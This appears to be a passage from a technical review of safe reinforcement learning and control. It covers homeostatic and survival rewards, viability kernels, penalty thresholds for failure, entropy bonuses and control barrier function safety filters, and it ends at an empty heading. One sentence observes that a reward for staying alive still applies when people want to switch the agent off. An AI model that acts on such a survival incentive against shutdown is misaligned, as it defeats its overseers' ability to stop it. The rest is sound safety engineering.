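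An agent that minimizes its drive over time may also accept a temporary increase to reach a lower drive later. This can be useful. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin give the example of fever, in which the body lets its temperature rise for a while because this helps restore the immune system to normal, which reduces the total deviation in the long run. But the increase can also be fatal. Suppose an agent can either stay at a drive of 5 forever or go to 12 for one step and then remain at 0. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sums of the drive, multiplied by 1 − γ, are 5 and 1.2, so the agent chooses the second option. If a drive above 10 is fatal and the simulation doesn't stop there, the agent learns to go through a fatal state to reach a drive of 0.

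An agent may pass the point of no return well before it reaches the limit of the safe region. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which uses drive reduction as the reward, describes agents whose poor condition makes it harder for them to recover, and calls this feedback vulnerability. In terms of viability theory, vulnerability shrinks the viability kernel but not the constraint set, and a drive that measures only the distance to the set point doesn't reflect the change.

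Set points also restrict an agent more than limits do. An agent with a set point of 60% charge has a reason to recharge at 58%, even when it is in no danger. Candia-Rivera's preferred ranges avoid this because they penalize only deviations from the range. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), changing only the set point could also make the best behaviour switch suddenly from one pattern to another.

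A set point is often easier to learn from than a boundary because it gives a signal in every state. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin list agents that used homeostatic rewards while learning from images, controlling continuous movements or running on real robots. They also describe work by Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action. In complex environments, this worked better than a single learner.

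### The probability of staying alive as a reward

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, criticised earlier work on artificial survival for using hand-made rewards, because an agent that maximises such a reward is not guaranteed to survive. Yoshida starts instead from p(s), the probability that an agent in state s will be alive at the next step. Using p(s) replaces the sharp boundary of the constraint set with a gradual one.

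The chance of surviving a whole trajectory is the product p(s₀) × p(s₁) × p(s₂) and so on. Reinforcement learning maximises sums, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum, which suggests the reward

r = log p(s).

It is zero when survival is certain and negative otherwise.

This settles the matter for a single trajectory, but a policy usually leads to many possible trajectories. Its true chance of survival is the average of their products, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Yoshida handles the difference with a *variational* argument, which replaces a quantity that is hard to maximise with a lower bound that is easier. It goes as follows:

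1. Take a second policy and call the trajectories it produces Q. The log-probability that the original policy survives equals a bound plus a term that measures how far Q differs from the original policy's surviving trajectories.
2. That term can't be negative, so the log-probability is at least as large as the bound.
3. The bound itself is the expected sum of log p(s) under Q, minus a penalty for how far Q differs from all of the original policy's trajectories.
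4. Adjust the second policy to raise the bound, then make the original policy equal to it. The penalty becomes zero, and the expected sum of log p(s) is all that remains.

Yoshida therefore skips the alternation and lets an ordinary learning algorithm maximise that sum directly.

The bound is exact only if all of a policy's trajectories are equally survivable. When they aren't, the reward can favour the policy with the lower chance of survival. Suppose policy A is equally likely to lead to a trajectory the agent is certain to survive and one it has a 25% chance of surviving, while policy B always gives a 55% chance. The reward favours B, although A's overall chance of survival is 62.5%.

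| Policy | True chance of survival | Expected sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | −0.69 |
| B | 55% | −0.60 |

The agent chooses B, so Yoshida's claim that the survival problem reduces to reinforcement learning with this reward is too strong, although the error is toward avoiding very bad trajectories.

Certain death causes a worse problem, because the survival probability p(s) is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. With a sharp boundary, every policy with any chance of crossing it would score minus infinity, so the scores wouldn't distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one. The viability kernel doesn't distinguish them either in systems where every policy carries some risk. Yoshida avoids the infinite scores by requiring p(s) to be above zero everywhere.

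### The battery experiment

Yoshida tested the reward on a three-by-three grid containing one food object and one poisonous object. The agent can move or eat. Its battery loses 1 percentage point per step and gains 5 when it eats the food. Eating poison halves its chance of surviving the step. At the start, it doesn't know which object is food, and it can read its battery only to the nearest 5 percentage points.

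The agent learned to find the food and avoid the poison. Its median survival time grew with training, while that of an agent acting at random never exceeded 25 steps. The trained agent ate a median of zero poisonous objects, and its battery stayed near 60%.

That last result follows from the formula for survival. Apart from poison, the chance of surviving a step with battery level E is

exp(−(E − 60)²/1000),

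and its logarithm is simply −(E − 60)²/1000. The reward is a squared distance from 60.

| Battery | Reward | Chance of surviving the step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | −0.1 | 90% |
| 40% | −0.4 | 67% |
| 100% | −1.6 | 20% |
| 0% | −3.6 | 3% |

So this reward, which was meant to replace hand-made ones, still contains a set point the designer chose. As long as episodes don't end, it ranks policies exactly as drive reduction would with D = (E − 60)²/1000, because both amount to minimising the discounted sum of D. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to hold its battery at a chosen level, but not that survival requires that level, since most real machines don't have an 80% chance of dying whenever they are fully charged.

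A realistic survival curve might be nearly flat from 10% to 95% and fall steeply outside that range. Then log p(s) would act like a boundary, giving the agent little guidance in the middle of the range and a strong signal near the edges. The curve's shape determines whether log p(s) acts like a set point or a boundary, so someone still has to measure the curve. Yoshida suggests that evolution might supply it.

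Keramati and Gutkin equate their drive with *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability of finding an organism of a given species in a particular state. But rare states aren't always dangerous. A resting heart rate of 40 beats per minute is unusual in people but healthy in a trained cyclist.

### A cell whose limits come from its chemistry

In all these models the designer chooses the set points or the survival curve. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted the limits to follow from how the organism works. They also objected to describing life only by a boundary. If crossing it means death, the only rule is not to cross, which leaves no room for mistakes the organism can still correct. They add that an organism is usually doomed well before it falls apart, once decay overtakes its ability to maintain itself.

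This criticism is fair for the constraint set but less fair for viability theory, because the kernel marks such a point. However, the kernel alone doesn't measure how much help an organism in trouble needs.

In their model cell, the store A of self-reproducing chemicals depends on the concentration of food, F, and changes at the rate

A′ = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A.

The middle term is growth, the last is decay, and the first is the growth reaction running backwards, which matters when A is large.

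With the food level F at 1.4, growth and losses balance at A ≈ 1.76 and A ≈ 7.57. If a cell starts with A above 1.76, A settles at 7.57; if it starts below 1.76, A declines to zero. As F falls, the two values move closer together until they meet at F ≈ 1.09. Below that food level, every cell eventually dies, however large its initial store. Barandiaran and Egbert chose the model's reaction rates, and the 1.09 threshold follows from those rates rather than being set directly.

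This gives three kinds of living state:

- In the *viable region*, the cell survives if its food supply stays as it is.
- In the *precarious region*, only more food can save it.
- In the *terminal region*, it will die even if the food supply improves as fast as it can, for example because food can pass through the cell's membrane only at a limited rate.

A cell with A = 5 and F = 1 is precarious, and its store shrinks at a rate of about 1.9. At F = 1.4, the same store would grow at a rate of about 3.1.

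Barandiaran and Egbert's viable region is smaller than the viability kernel of a cell that can move, because the kernel also includes the precarious states from which the cell can reach enough food in time.

Barandiaran and Egbert's *normative field* is the cost of recovery described earlier, the smallest steady increase in food that would save a precarious cell in time. To compare it with behaviour, they simulated cells swimming around a patch of food. Like some bacteria, the cells keep going while the food gets richer and turn at random when it gets poorer. One cell started far away and eventually moved in the right direction, but died anyway. Another turned away from the food at one point and later left the viable region, but returned and survived.

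Barandiaran and Egbert call behaviour *norm-following* if it changes the food supply in the direction the field requires. By this definition, the first cell died while following the norm, and the second survived despite breaking it.

### Whether a cell can be wrong

The word "norm" is contentious here because David Hume argued that statements about what is the case don't imply anything about what ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert reply, using an idea from Immanuel Kant, that the norm comes from what makes the cell's existence possible, not from what the cell happens to do. Unlike a stone, which goes on existing if nothing happens to it, an organism has to keep rebuilding itself. Whether a coffee machine is broken, by contrast, depends on what people want from it.

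Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2013), in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, reject this and name Barandiaran and Egbert's model among their targets. They argue that cells have dispositions, as sugar has a disposition to dissolve in water, and that a norm is something that can hold a disposition back. After a doctor's warning, a heavy smoker is still disposed to light every cigarette in sight, but now has a rule to set against that disposition. A bacterium, they argue, has no such rule to set against its own dispositions.

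Heras-Escribano and colleagues also draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2, does so correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and insists that this is the same rule as before. Any behaviour can be made to fit a rule under some interpretation, so being right has to differ from seeming right to oneself, and they think that only correction by other people can establish the difference. Because nobody corrects a cell, they don't accept that its behaviour can be incorrect, though they accept that it is directed at a goal and can succeed or fail. They also think nobody can tell whether a cell died because it behaved badly or because its surroundings were hostile.

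The model of swimming cells is a good answer to this last claim because it distinguishes a cell that moves the right way and still starves from one that moves the wrong way when food is within reach.

It doesn't answer the rest of the objection. Barandiaran and Egbert call norms "virtual", meaning that they describe what would have to change for the cell to live but don't affect what it does. They also accept that their cell follows the food without responding to the state of its own chemistry, and that agency in the full sense may require more. The field establishes a conditional fact about the cell, that if it is to survive, its food must increase by at least a certain amount. Calling this fact a norm adds nothing to the calculation.

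The assumption that survival is the goal needs a separate justification, even for animals. Keramati and Gutkin note that survival may be only a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young. For an artificial agent, the designer has to decide whether the assumption holds, and a reward for staying alive still applies when people want to switch the agent off.

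## Penalties for failure in ordinary reward maximisation

Most agents have a task besides staying safe. The usual way to combine the two is to keep the task reward and subtract a penalty, p, when the agent enters the failure set. Any standard learning algorithm can maximise this combined reward without first computing a kernel or a safety value.

If the penalty for failure is too small, an agent can maximise its reward by failing. Suppose a robot is safe on flat ground but earns nothing there. It can also roll down a slope that it can't climb back up, earning 1 per step for twelve steps and landing in a river on the twelfth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the twelve rewards are worth 7.2 at the start, and the penalty for landing in the river is discounted to 31% of its size. The robot therefore rolls into the river if the penalty is 20, which is discounted to 6.3, but stays on the flat ground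 if the penalty is 25, which is discounted to 7.8.

### A finite penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty solves this problem. They assume that the system is deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that an agent outside the viability kernel always fails within a fixed number of steps T. Under these assumptions, there is a finite threshold p* such that, for any penalty above p*, every policy that maximises the penalised reward keeps the agent in the kernel if it starts there. Such a policy also earns as much as any policy that never fails, so it is optimal for the constrained task.

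The proof compares what states are worth inside and outside the kernel:

1. Outside the kernel, failure comes within T steps, so the penalty lowers the total by at least γᵀp. The rewards collected on the way are bounded. Raising p therefore makes every state outside the kernel as unattractive as one likes.
2. Inside the kernel, some policy never fails and so never pays. What it earns doesn't depend on p, which puts a fixed floor under the value of these states.
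3. Once p is large enough, the best state outside is worth less than the worst state inside, even counting the reward for the step across the edge. Any policy that leaves the kernel would then do better by staying in at that step, so it isn't optimal.
4. Every optimal policy therefore stays in the kernel and pays no penalty. All that is left to compare is the task reward of the safe policies.

Raising the penalty further, from 30 to 3,000 say, changes only the value of states that an optimal agent never visits.

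In discrete time, the threshold is

p* = [ R_out (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − W ] / γᵀ.

R_out is the highest reward outside the kernel, R_leave is the highest reward for an action that isn't viable, and R_stay is the lowest reward for a viable action. W, the worst safe value, is the total reward that the best safe policy earns from the least favourable state in the kernel.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst safe value is 0 and T = 10. With γ = 0.9, the bracket is 7.97 and γᵀ is 0.349, so the threshold is about 23, which is exactly the robot's break-even point on the slope. With γ = 0.5, the bracket is 4.00 and γᵀ is 1/1,024, so the threshold is about 4,095. The short-sighted agent has less to gain from leaving, because it also discounts the later rewards. The penalty must still be about 180 times as large, because the agent discounts a penalty so far ahead to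 almost nothing.

| Discount factor | Rewards 0 to 1, T = 10 | Rewards 0 to 1, T = 50 | Rewards −1 to 0, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,095 | 4.5 million billion | 4,096 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 2,147 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 13 | 68 | 112 |

The last column assumes that in the worst safe state the agent loses 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.99 these losses add up to a discounted total of 100. Failure ends them, which gives a far-sighted agent a different reason to fail. Raising γ therefore lowers the threshold only up to a point.

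Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, found a similar threshold by a shorter argument. In their version the agent stays in the failure state and pays C at every step from then on, and the penalty is large enough if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where H is the longest time to failure. They count H from the unsafe action, although they define it from the state that the action leads to, so the exponent should be H + 1. With that correction, the payments from failure onwards are worth 21.9 for γ = 0.9 and 4,094 for γ = 0.5. Both are exactly 1 below the figures in the table, because Massiani and colleagues allow for one more reward on the failure step itself.

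### What the assumptions rule out

If the rewards outside the kernel had no upper limit, then for any penalty, some path that ends in failure would earn enough reward to outweigh it. The bound T on the time to failure matters for a similar reason, because if an agent could delay failure without limit, discounting would shrink any penalty to almost nothing.

For example, let x measure how far a pole leans, with x′ = x + u and a motor that supplies any u between −1 and 1. The pole falls permanently when x reaches 2 or −2. The motor can keep it from falling only if x is between −1 and 1, so that range is the kernel. If x is 1 + ε, the pole falls after ln(1/ε) seconds even if the motor pushes back as hard as possible. That is about 14 seconds when ε is one millionth and 28 seconds when ε is one trillionth.

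Now suppose the agent earns 1 per second while x is above 1 and nothing elsewhere, and discounts a delay of t seconds by e^(−t). If it crosses the edge by ε, it earns 1 − ε and loses only pε to the penalty. For any finite penalty, even a million, the agent does better by crossing by a small enough amount than by staying in the kernel.

Many smooth models behave like this because their dynamics are *Lipschitz*, meaning that the velocity changes at most in proportion to the change in state. Two trajectories that start very close together then stay close for a long time, even if one starts from a safe state and the other from a state where failure is unavoidable. Massiani and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't cover such models in continuous time without further conditions. The braking cart doesn't have this problem, because the path along the edge of its kernel ends at the wall and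 any worse path hits the wall within v/2 seconds.

They also argue that the models are wrong on this point. For example, the equations for a landing honeybee imply that it slows down without ever touching the ground, yet its legs reach the ground and it lands. Likewise, a common model of walking contains states from which an unavoidable fall takes infinitely many steps, which doesn't happen to people or robots. This defence is fair for a real machine, but it helps less when an agent learns in simulation, because there it maximises reward under the model's dynamics. Splitting time and space into finite steps makes T finite, but T can still be large, and the threshold grows roughly as 1/γᵀ.

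The theorem also requires a nonempty kernel, and random disturbances can make it empty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a time limit and a confidence level, as Doyen and De Lara did. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over if some states remain safe under every disturbance. If no states do, or if the designer accepts a nonzero risk, a penalty alone can't reliably hold the risk at the chosen level.

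### How the task reward moves the threshold

Massiani and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.6 to compute penalty thresholds for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range.

| Task reward | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target orbit with no radial speed, 0 elsewhere | Anything above 0 |
| 1 anywhere near the target position, at any speed | 111 |
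| −1 at high speed, and a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

Only a safe satellite can receive the first reward. The second also rewards a satellite that is passing the target too fast to recover. The third lowers the return from some safe states, because a satellite that starts out fast loses reward by slowing down. The best state under all three is at or near the same orbit, so the size of the threshold depends little on how dangerous that orbit is.

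If the task reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty works. The sign of the agent's best total then identifies the kernel, as in the sum that Solanki and colleagues studied.

The threshold also depends on how early the penalty is applied on the way to failure. In another of their examples, a robot on a shelf receives a reward of −1 per second until it reaches the far end, and +1 per second while falling off the near end. If the fall takes 3 seconds and the penalty is applied when the robot hits the floor, the penalty has to exceed 39. If the fall takes 1 second, 4.4 is enough. Penalising the robot as it leaves the shelf, and ending the episode there, lowers the threshold to about 1. Designers who know even some of the states from which failure is unavoidable can therefore use much smaller penalties.

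### Why not choose an enormous penalty

An engineer who can't compute the threshold could choose a very large penalty, such as a billion, because the theorem implies that exceeding the threshold does no harm to the best policy. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find that policy.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) tried penalties from 0 to 5 in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without entering lava. The agent earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced a quarter of its choices. The agent learned to enter the lava when the penalty was small, and took longer to learn when it was large.

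Part of the reason is numerical. With γ = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 2 in total, while the penalty has to be above 4,095. A neural network that estimates the penalty to within 1% can be off by 41, about twenty times the range of the task's values. A network also uses the same parameters for all states, so a very low value outside the kernel can distort the estimates inside it. The proof relies on the values of different states being independent, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough when they aren't. They recommend the smallest penalty that works and warn that a very large one can discourage exploration.

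Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a formula for random systems, in tasks that always end and don't discount:

penalty = (R_max − R_min) × D / C.

D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode. C is the smallest difference that the choice of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. If each step costs between 0 and 1, D is 20 steps and C is 10%, the penalty is 200. The less control the agent has, the larger the penalty must be. The paper also states that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe policies whatever the task. This can't be right, because an agent whose goal lies well away from the lava needs no penalty.

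D and C are hard to measure, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent set its own penalty, equal to the gap between the highest and lowest values it has learned so far. In the lava world, this balanced safety and training time well, and the penalty grew as they made the agent's movements more random.

### Counting the viable actions

A penalty above the threshold keeps the agent in the kernel but does not affect where in the kernel it goes. A cart that earns reward for speed will brake only at the last moment, which is the "full steam" approach that Maderner wanted to prevent.

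In *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019), Heim, von Rohr and colleagues propose judging a state by how many viable actions it leaves. This is a count if the agent chooses from a list of actions, or the length, area or volume of the viable part if it chooses from a continuous range. Their example is a spaceship hovering over a planet whose gravity gets stronger near the ground. At the lowest height from which the ship can still avoid a crash, only one thruster setting will work.

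Suppose the cart is moving at 6 metres per second and its controller picks a braking strength between 0 and 2 every half second.

| Distance to the wall | Viable braking strengths | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m or more | 0 to 2 | 100% |
| 11 m | 0.63 to 2 | 68% |
| 10 m | 1.30 to 2 | 35% |
| 9 m | 2 only | 0% |

At 9 metres the cart is still in the kernel, but a single strength has no length, so the measure is zero.

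Unlike the distance to the wall, this measure accounts for the cart's speed and brakes. It also stops rising at 12 metres, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to retreat a kilometre. But a form of the units problem remains, because the measure depends on how the control is expressed. If the controller chose the square of the braking strength instead, the viable share at 10 metres would be 58%.

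Heim and Spröwitz found that the number of viable combinations predicts how much error a controller can tolerate. They compared two model runners with the same kernel. The runner with a jointed leg has 36% more viable combinations of height and landing angle than the runner with a plain spring leg. It can keep running with errors of up to 20 degrees in every landing angle, compared with 10.75 degrees for the other.

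An agent can learn the measure by trial and error. After each action it records the current estimate for the state it has reached, or zero if it has failed. The zeros spread backwards, first to states where every action fails immediately and then to states that lead only to those, much as Saint-Pierre's algorithm deletes states. A statistical model estimates the measure for combinations of state and action that the agent hasn't tried. When Heim and colleagues tested this on the runner with the plain spring, the agent found most of the viable combinations, but 8% of 500 trials ended in failure, a rate that is tolerable for a small robot but not for an aeroplane.

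*Viability of Future Actions* points out that the count of viable actions doesn't reflect how many options remain after the next step. For example, a room might have ten doors, nine of which open onto narrow ledges where only one step is safe, while the tenth leads to a field. All ten doors are viable actions, so the room gets a high score, but an agent that picks its door slightly at random will probably end up on a ledge.

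### A bonus for varied actions

A common technique in reinforcement learning turns out to do something close to counting viable actions over the long run. *Entropy regularisation* adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action varied. The entropy of a policy π at state x is

H = −Σ π(a|x) ln π(a|x),

summed over the actions a. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and at most ln n if it has n actions, when it takes them all equally often. The agent then maximises the expected value of

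Σ γᵗ (rₜ + αHₜ).

The *temperature* α sets the weight of variety relative to reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the bonus is usually added to help the agent explore, keep it from settling too early on one of several similar actions, and smooth training. *Viability of Future Actions* instead examines how the bonus affects the finished policy.

A policy that never fails can use only viable actions, so its bonus in a state with n of them is at most α ln n. To collect a large bonus over time, the agent has to spend its time in states with many viable actions, which usually keeps it away from the edge of the kernel. The room with ten doors is no longer attractive, because the agent gets the bonus for a door only by going through it fairly often, and it then gets little bonus on the ledge.

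The paper demonstrates this on a grid with three cliff cells in the middle of the bottom row. The agent starts at the bottom left and loses 1 per step until it reaches the column on the right. A fence blocks every move into the cliff, so the agent can't fall and faces no penalty for falling. The cliff's only effect is that the agent has three moves instead of four in the cells beside it, which cuts the largest possible bonus from 1.39α to 1.10α. At a temperature of α = 4, this reduces the bonus by up to 1.15 per step, which is more than the 1 the agent loses by taking an extra step.

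At low temperatures, the agent's most likely path runs close to the cliff. As the temperature rises, the path moves further from the cliff and takes longer. When the reward is removed, leaving only the bonus, an agent that starts on the left heads for the top left corner. It no longer goes to the target, which also offers four moves, because the route there passes cells that offer fewer.

### Penalties and the bonus together

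Without a fence, only a penalty discourages the agent from entering the cliff, and the theorem no longer holds exactly. The best policy under entropy regularisation chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the expected total reward from taking that action, including the entropy bonus. This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty exactly reproduces the problem in which failure is impossible.

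Suppose a state has one safe action with Q = 0 and one fatal action with Q = −p.

| Penalty | Temperature | Probability of the fatal action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.67% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0045% |
| 10 | 5 | 12% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0045% |

An agent that faces this choice a thousand times has about a 0.1% chance of surviving in the first case and about a 96% chance in the second. The table also shows that the penalty has to grow with the temperature, because a high enough temperature makes the probabilities nearly equal for any fixed penalty.

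*Viability of Future Actions* proves that a large enough penalty makes the probability of every fatal action arbitrarily small and brings the rest of the policy arbitrarily close to the optimal policy under a hard safety constraint. A finite penalty is also enough to match the constrained policy's most likely action in each state exactly, as long as no two actions tie. In practice this matters more than the remaining probabilities, because engineers often have the trained agent always take its most likely action.

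### The noise tests

The same paper tests whether such policies withstand errors that were absent from training. It uses two standard simulated tasks and *soft actor-critic*, a widely used algorithm for entropy-regularised learning. In the first task, a motor holds up a pendulum that starts upright, and the task fails if the pendulum tips 90 degrees. The reward favours an angle of 40 degrees, which is too far over for the motor to hold. At higher temperatures, the agent settles closer to upright. In the second task, a one-legged hopping robot must not fall over.

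The agent trained without noise. In the tests, it always chose its most likely action, and the experimenters added a random error to that action at every step. The table gives the average share of episodes without a failure, over 25 training runs per temperature and 100 episodes per run.

| Temperature | Pendulum, errors up to 1 | Pendulum, errors up to 2 | Hopper, no errors | Hopper, errors up to 0.5 | Hopper, errors up to 1 |
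|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Errors of 2 for the pendulum and 1 for the hopper are as large as the strongest command the agent can give. The improvement on the pendulum is large and fairly consistent. The hopper's results vary widely between training runs, and at a temperature of 1 the hopper fell in 11% of episodes even without errors.

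Some of the hopper's robustness also comes from moving less. At higher temperatures it hopped more slowly, and in some runs it learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. The tests cover only errors in the agent's own actions, and a gust of wind or a faulty sensor could have a different effect. The link between the bonus and robustness has so far been shown only in experiments, not proved.

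### When the bonus leads the wrong way

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) describe the opposite effect in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. In their smallest example, an agent first chooses between two states and then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1.

Without the entropy bonus, an agent goes to the good state and earns 1. With the bonus at a temperature of 1, the good state is worth about 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61, because the range of numbers that work there is only 0.2 wide. The bad state is worth about −1 + ln 2 = −0.31, because the agent can use the full range. The agent therefore chooses the bad state, where it is certain to lose. Soft actor-critic learned to make this choice, while PPO, which doesn't maximise entropy in this way, learned to choose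 the good state.

This is compatible with the results on the cliff, because the penalty of 1 in the bad state is too small relative to the temperature. If the penalty for losing were 20 there as well, the bad state would be worth −19.3 and the agent would avoid it. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 would also make the agent avoid it, since the good state would then be worth 0.84 and the bad state −0.93.

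However, some tasks require passing through states with very few viable actions, and there the bonus hinders the task even if the penalty is large enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated four-rotor drone to follow a path. Soft actor-critic learned to fly it with simplified dynamics but failed every time with realistic ones, while PPO succeeded. They attribute the failures to moments when only a narrow range of commands keeps the drone under control.

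## Barrier functions and safety filters

A *safety filter* checks each of an agent's actions just before it takes effect, passing viable actions and replacing the others. It leaves the agent as it is, whereas a penalty or an entropy bonus changes which behaviour earns the most reward. The same filter can work with a trained network, a hand-written controller or a human driver.

A filter that only checks whether the next state is in the viability kernel still lets the agent approach the kernel's edge at what Maderner calls "full steam". Control barrier functions limit the speed of that approach.

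### A limit on how fast the gap may shrink

Let h be a smooth function of the state that is zero or positive exactly on a chosen safe set. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it, h is a *control barrier function* if in every state some available control u satisfies

h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here h′(x, u) is the rate at which h changes under that control, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is to multiply h by a positive constant, also written α, which gives h′ ≥ −αh. With α = 1 per second, h may shrink by at most 10 metres per second when it is 10 metres, at most 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre, and not at all when it is zero.

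A controller that always respects this limit never leaves the safe set. To see why, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(h′ + αh), and the condition keeps the bracket from being negative, so the product never falls below its starting value. Therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

If h starts at zero or above, the right-hand side is never negative, so h can approach zero but can't fall below it.

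Nagumo's condition restricts the state's motion only at the edge of the safe set. Some earlier barrier methods required h′ ≥ 0 everywhere, which forbids any loss of margin, however large the margin. The modern condition lies between the two and excludes very little. Ames and colleagues report that if a sufficiently smooth controller can keep the state inside a closed and bounded set with a regular edge, then h satisfies the condition on that set for some α.

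### The smallest change to a proposed action

The condition says which controls are acceptable but not which one to use. A filter therefore starts from the agent's proposed control, u_nom, and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to h′(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

The filter returns the agent's proposed control if it meets the condition, and otherwise returns the nearest control that does. Suppose a robot can choose its velocity freely and is 10 centimetres from a wall, with α = 1 per second. If the agent proposes moving at 0.5 metres per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.1 metres per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

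When the control enters the velocity linearly, the condition is linear in u and the problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) reports that controllers of this form have run on a walking robot and on scale-model cars 200 to 1,000 times a second. The same program is the starting point of *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), which is about building controllers from parts.

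This approach also avoids part of the problem with units. Each constraint has its own inequality, so the designer doesn't have to compare a battery margin with a temperature margin. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies both sides of the temperature inequality by 1.8, so the same controls satisfy it. But the designer still has to choose α for each constraint and decide how to weigh a degree of steering against a unit of braking in ‖u − u_nom‖.

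### Two barrier functions for the cart

The obvious candidate for the braking cart is its distance to the wall, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, so the condition is

−v ≥ −αd.

The braking strength u doesn't appear in the condition. With α = 1 per second, a cart coasting at 6 metres per second meets the condition until it is 6 metres from the wall, although it needs 9 metres to stop. After that, no braking strength meets the condition. A smaller α gives an earlier warning, but the filter still can't choose a braking strength. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that even unlimited actuators don't help when the control is missing from the first derivative of h.

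One remedy is to differentiate again, since the braking strength does appear in the second derivative, d″ = u. Ames, Coogan and colleagues describe *exponential* barrier functions of this kind. For the cart, with the same gain p at both stages, the condition becomes

u ≥ 2pv − p²d,

and the cart must start at a distance of at least v/p. This works if the brake can deliver whatever the formula demands. With p = 1, a cart at 12 metres per second starts braking 24 metres from the wall, but it needs 36 metres to stop. With p = 1/6, the formula never demands more than the brake's limit of 2 at speeds up to 12 metres per second. However, the cart must then start at least 72 metres away, twice the distance it needs.

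The safety value is a better candidate. With h = d − v²/4, the rate of change is −v(1 − u/2), and the condition becomes

u ≥ 2 − 2αh/v.

On the edge of the kernel, h is zero and the condition requires u = 2. Full braking then holds h constant, so the condition can be met everywhere in the kernel. The table gives the minimum braking strength at 6 metres per second.

| Distance to the wall | h | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
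|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 m | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 m | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 m | 1 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 9 m | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A small α makes the filter intervene early and gently, while a large one delays it almost until the edge.

Following the gradient of h makes the cart brake even a kilometre from the wall, but enforcing this limit does not. At that distance and 6 metres per second, the filter with α = 1 would allow h to shrink by 991 metres per second, and coasting shrinks it by only 6. The agent is therefore free to pursue its task when it is far from the edge. It needs a task or some other source of proposed actions, because the barrier condition doesn't rank the acceptable ones.

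Ames, Xu and colleagues use essentially the cart's formula to keep a car in its lane. Their barrier is d − v²/(2a), where d is the sideways distance left before the car reaches its permitted limit, v is its sideways speed, and a is the greatest permitted sideways acceleration. When a is 2 metres per second squared, the barrier is d − v²/4.

Their work on cruise control shows that a barrier can fail even when the control does appear in the condition. They required the gap to the car ahead, in metres, to be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second, and first defined h as the gap minus this minimum. In simulation, the filter kept the required gap but exceeded the limits on comfortable acceleration and braking. With a second barrier that included a braking limit of a quarter of gravitational acceleration, the car braked earlier and met both requirements.

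### Barriers from a backup manoeuvre

For systems without such a formula, Ames, Coogan and colleagues construct h from a fixed emergency manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. They define h as the smallest margin that would occur if the agent began the manoeuvre now. Under mild conditions, h is a control barrier function. A poor manoeuvre makes the safe set smaller than the viability kernel, but every state in the set is still safe.

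Suppose the cart's backup manoeuvre is braking at half strength, so that h = d − v²/2. At 6 metres per second, the filter keeps the cart at least 18 metres from the wall instead of 9, but this leaves braking power in reserve. If a gust pushes the cart to 17 metres, h is −1, and full braking raises h, initially by 6 metres per second, until the cart is back in the set. With the full safety value as the barrier, a cart pushed outside the set can't return, because even full braking only holds h constant. Ames and colleagues list recovery after small errors as an advantage of barrier functions, but it requires reserve braking power.

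### Conflicts and dead ends

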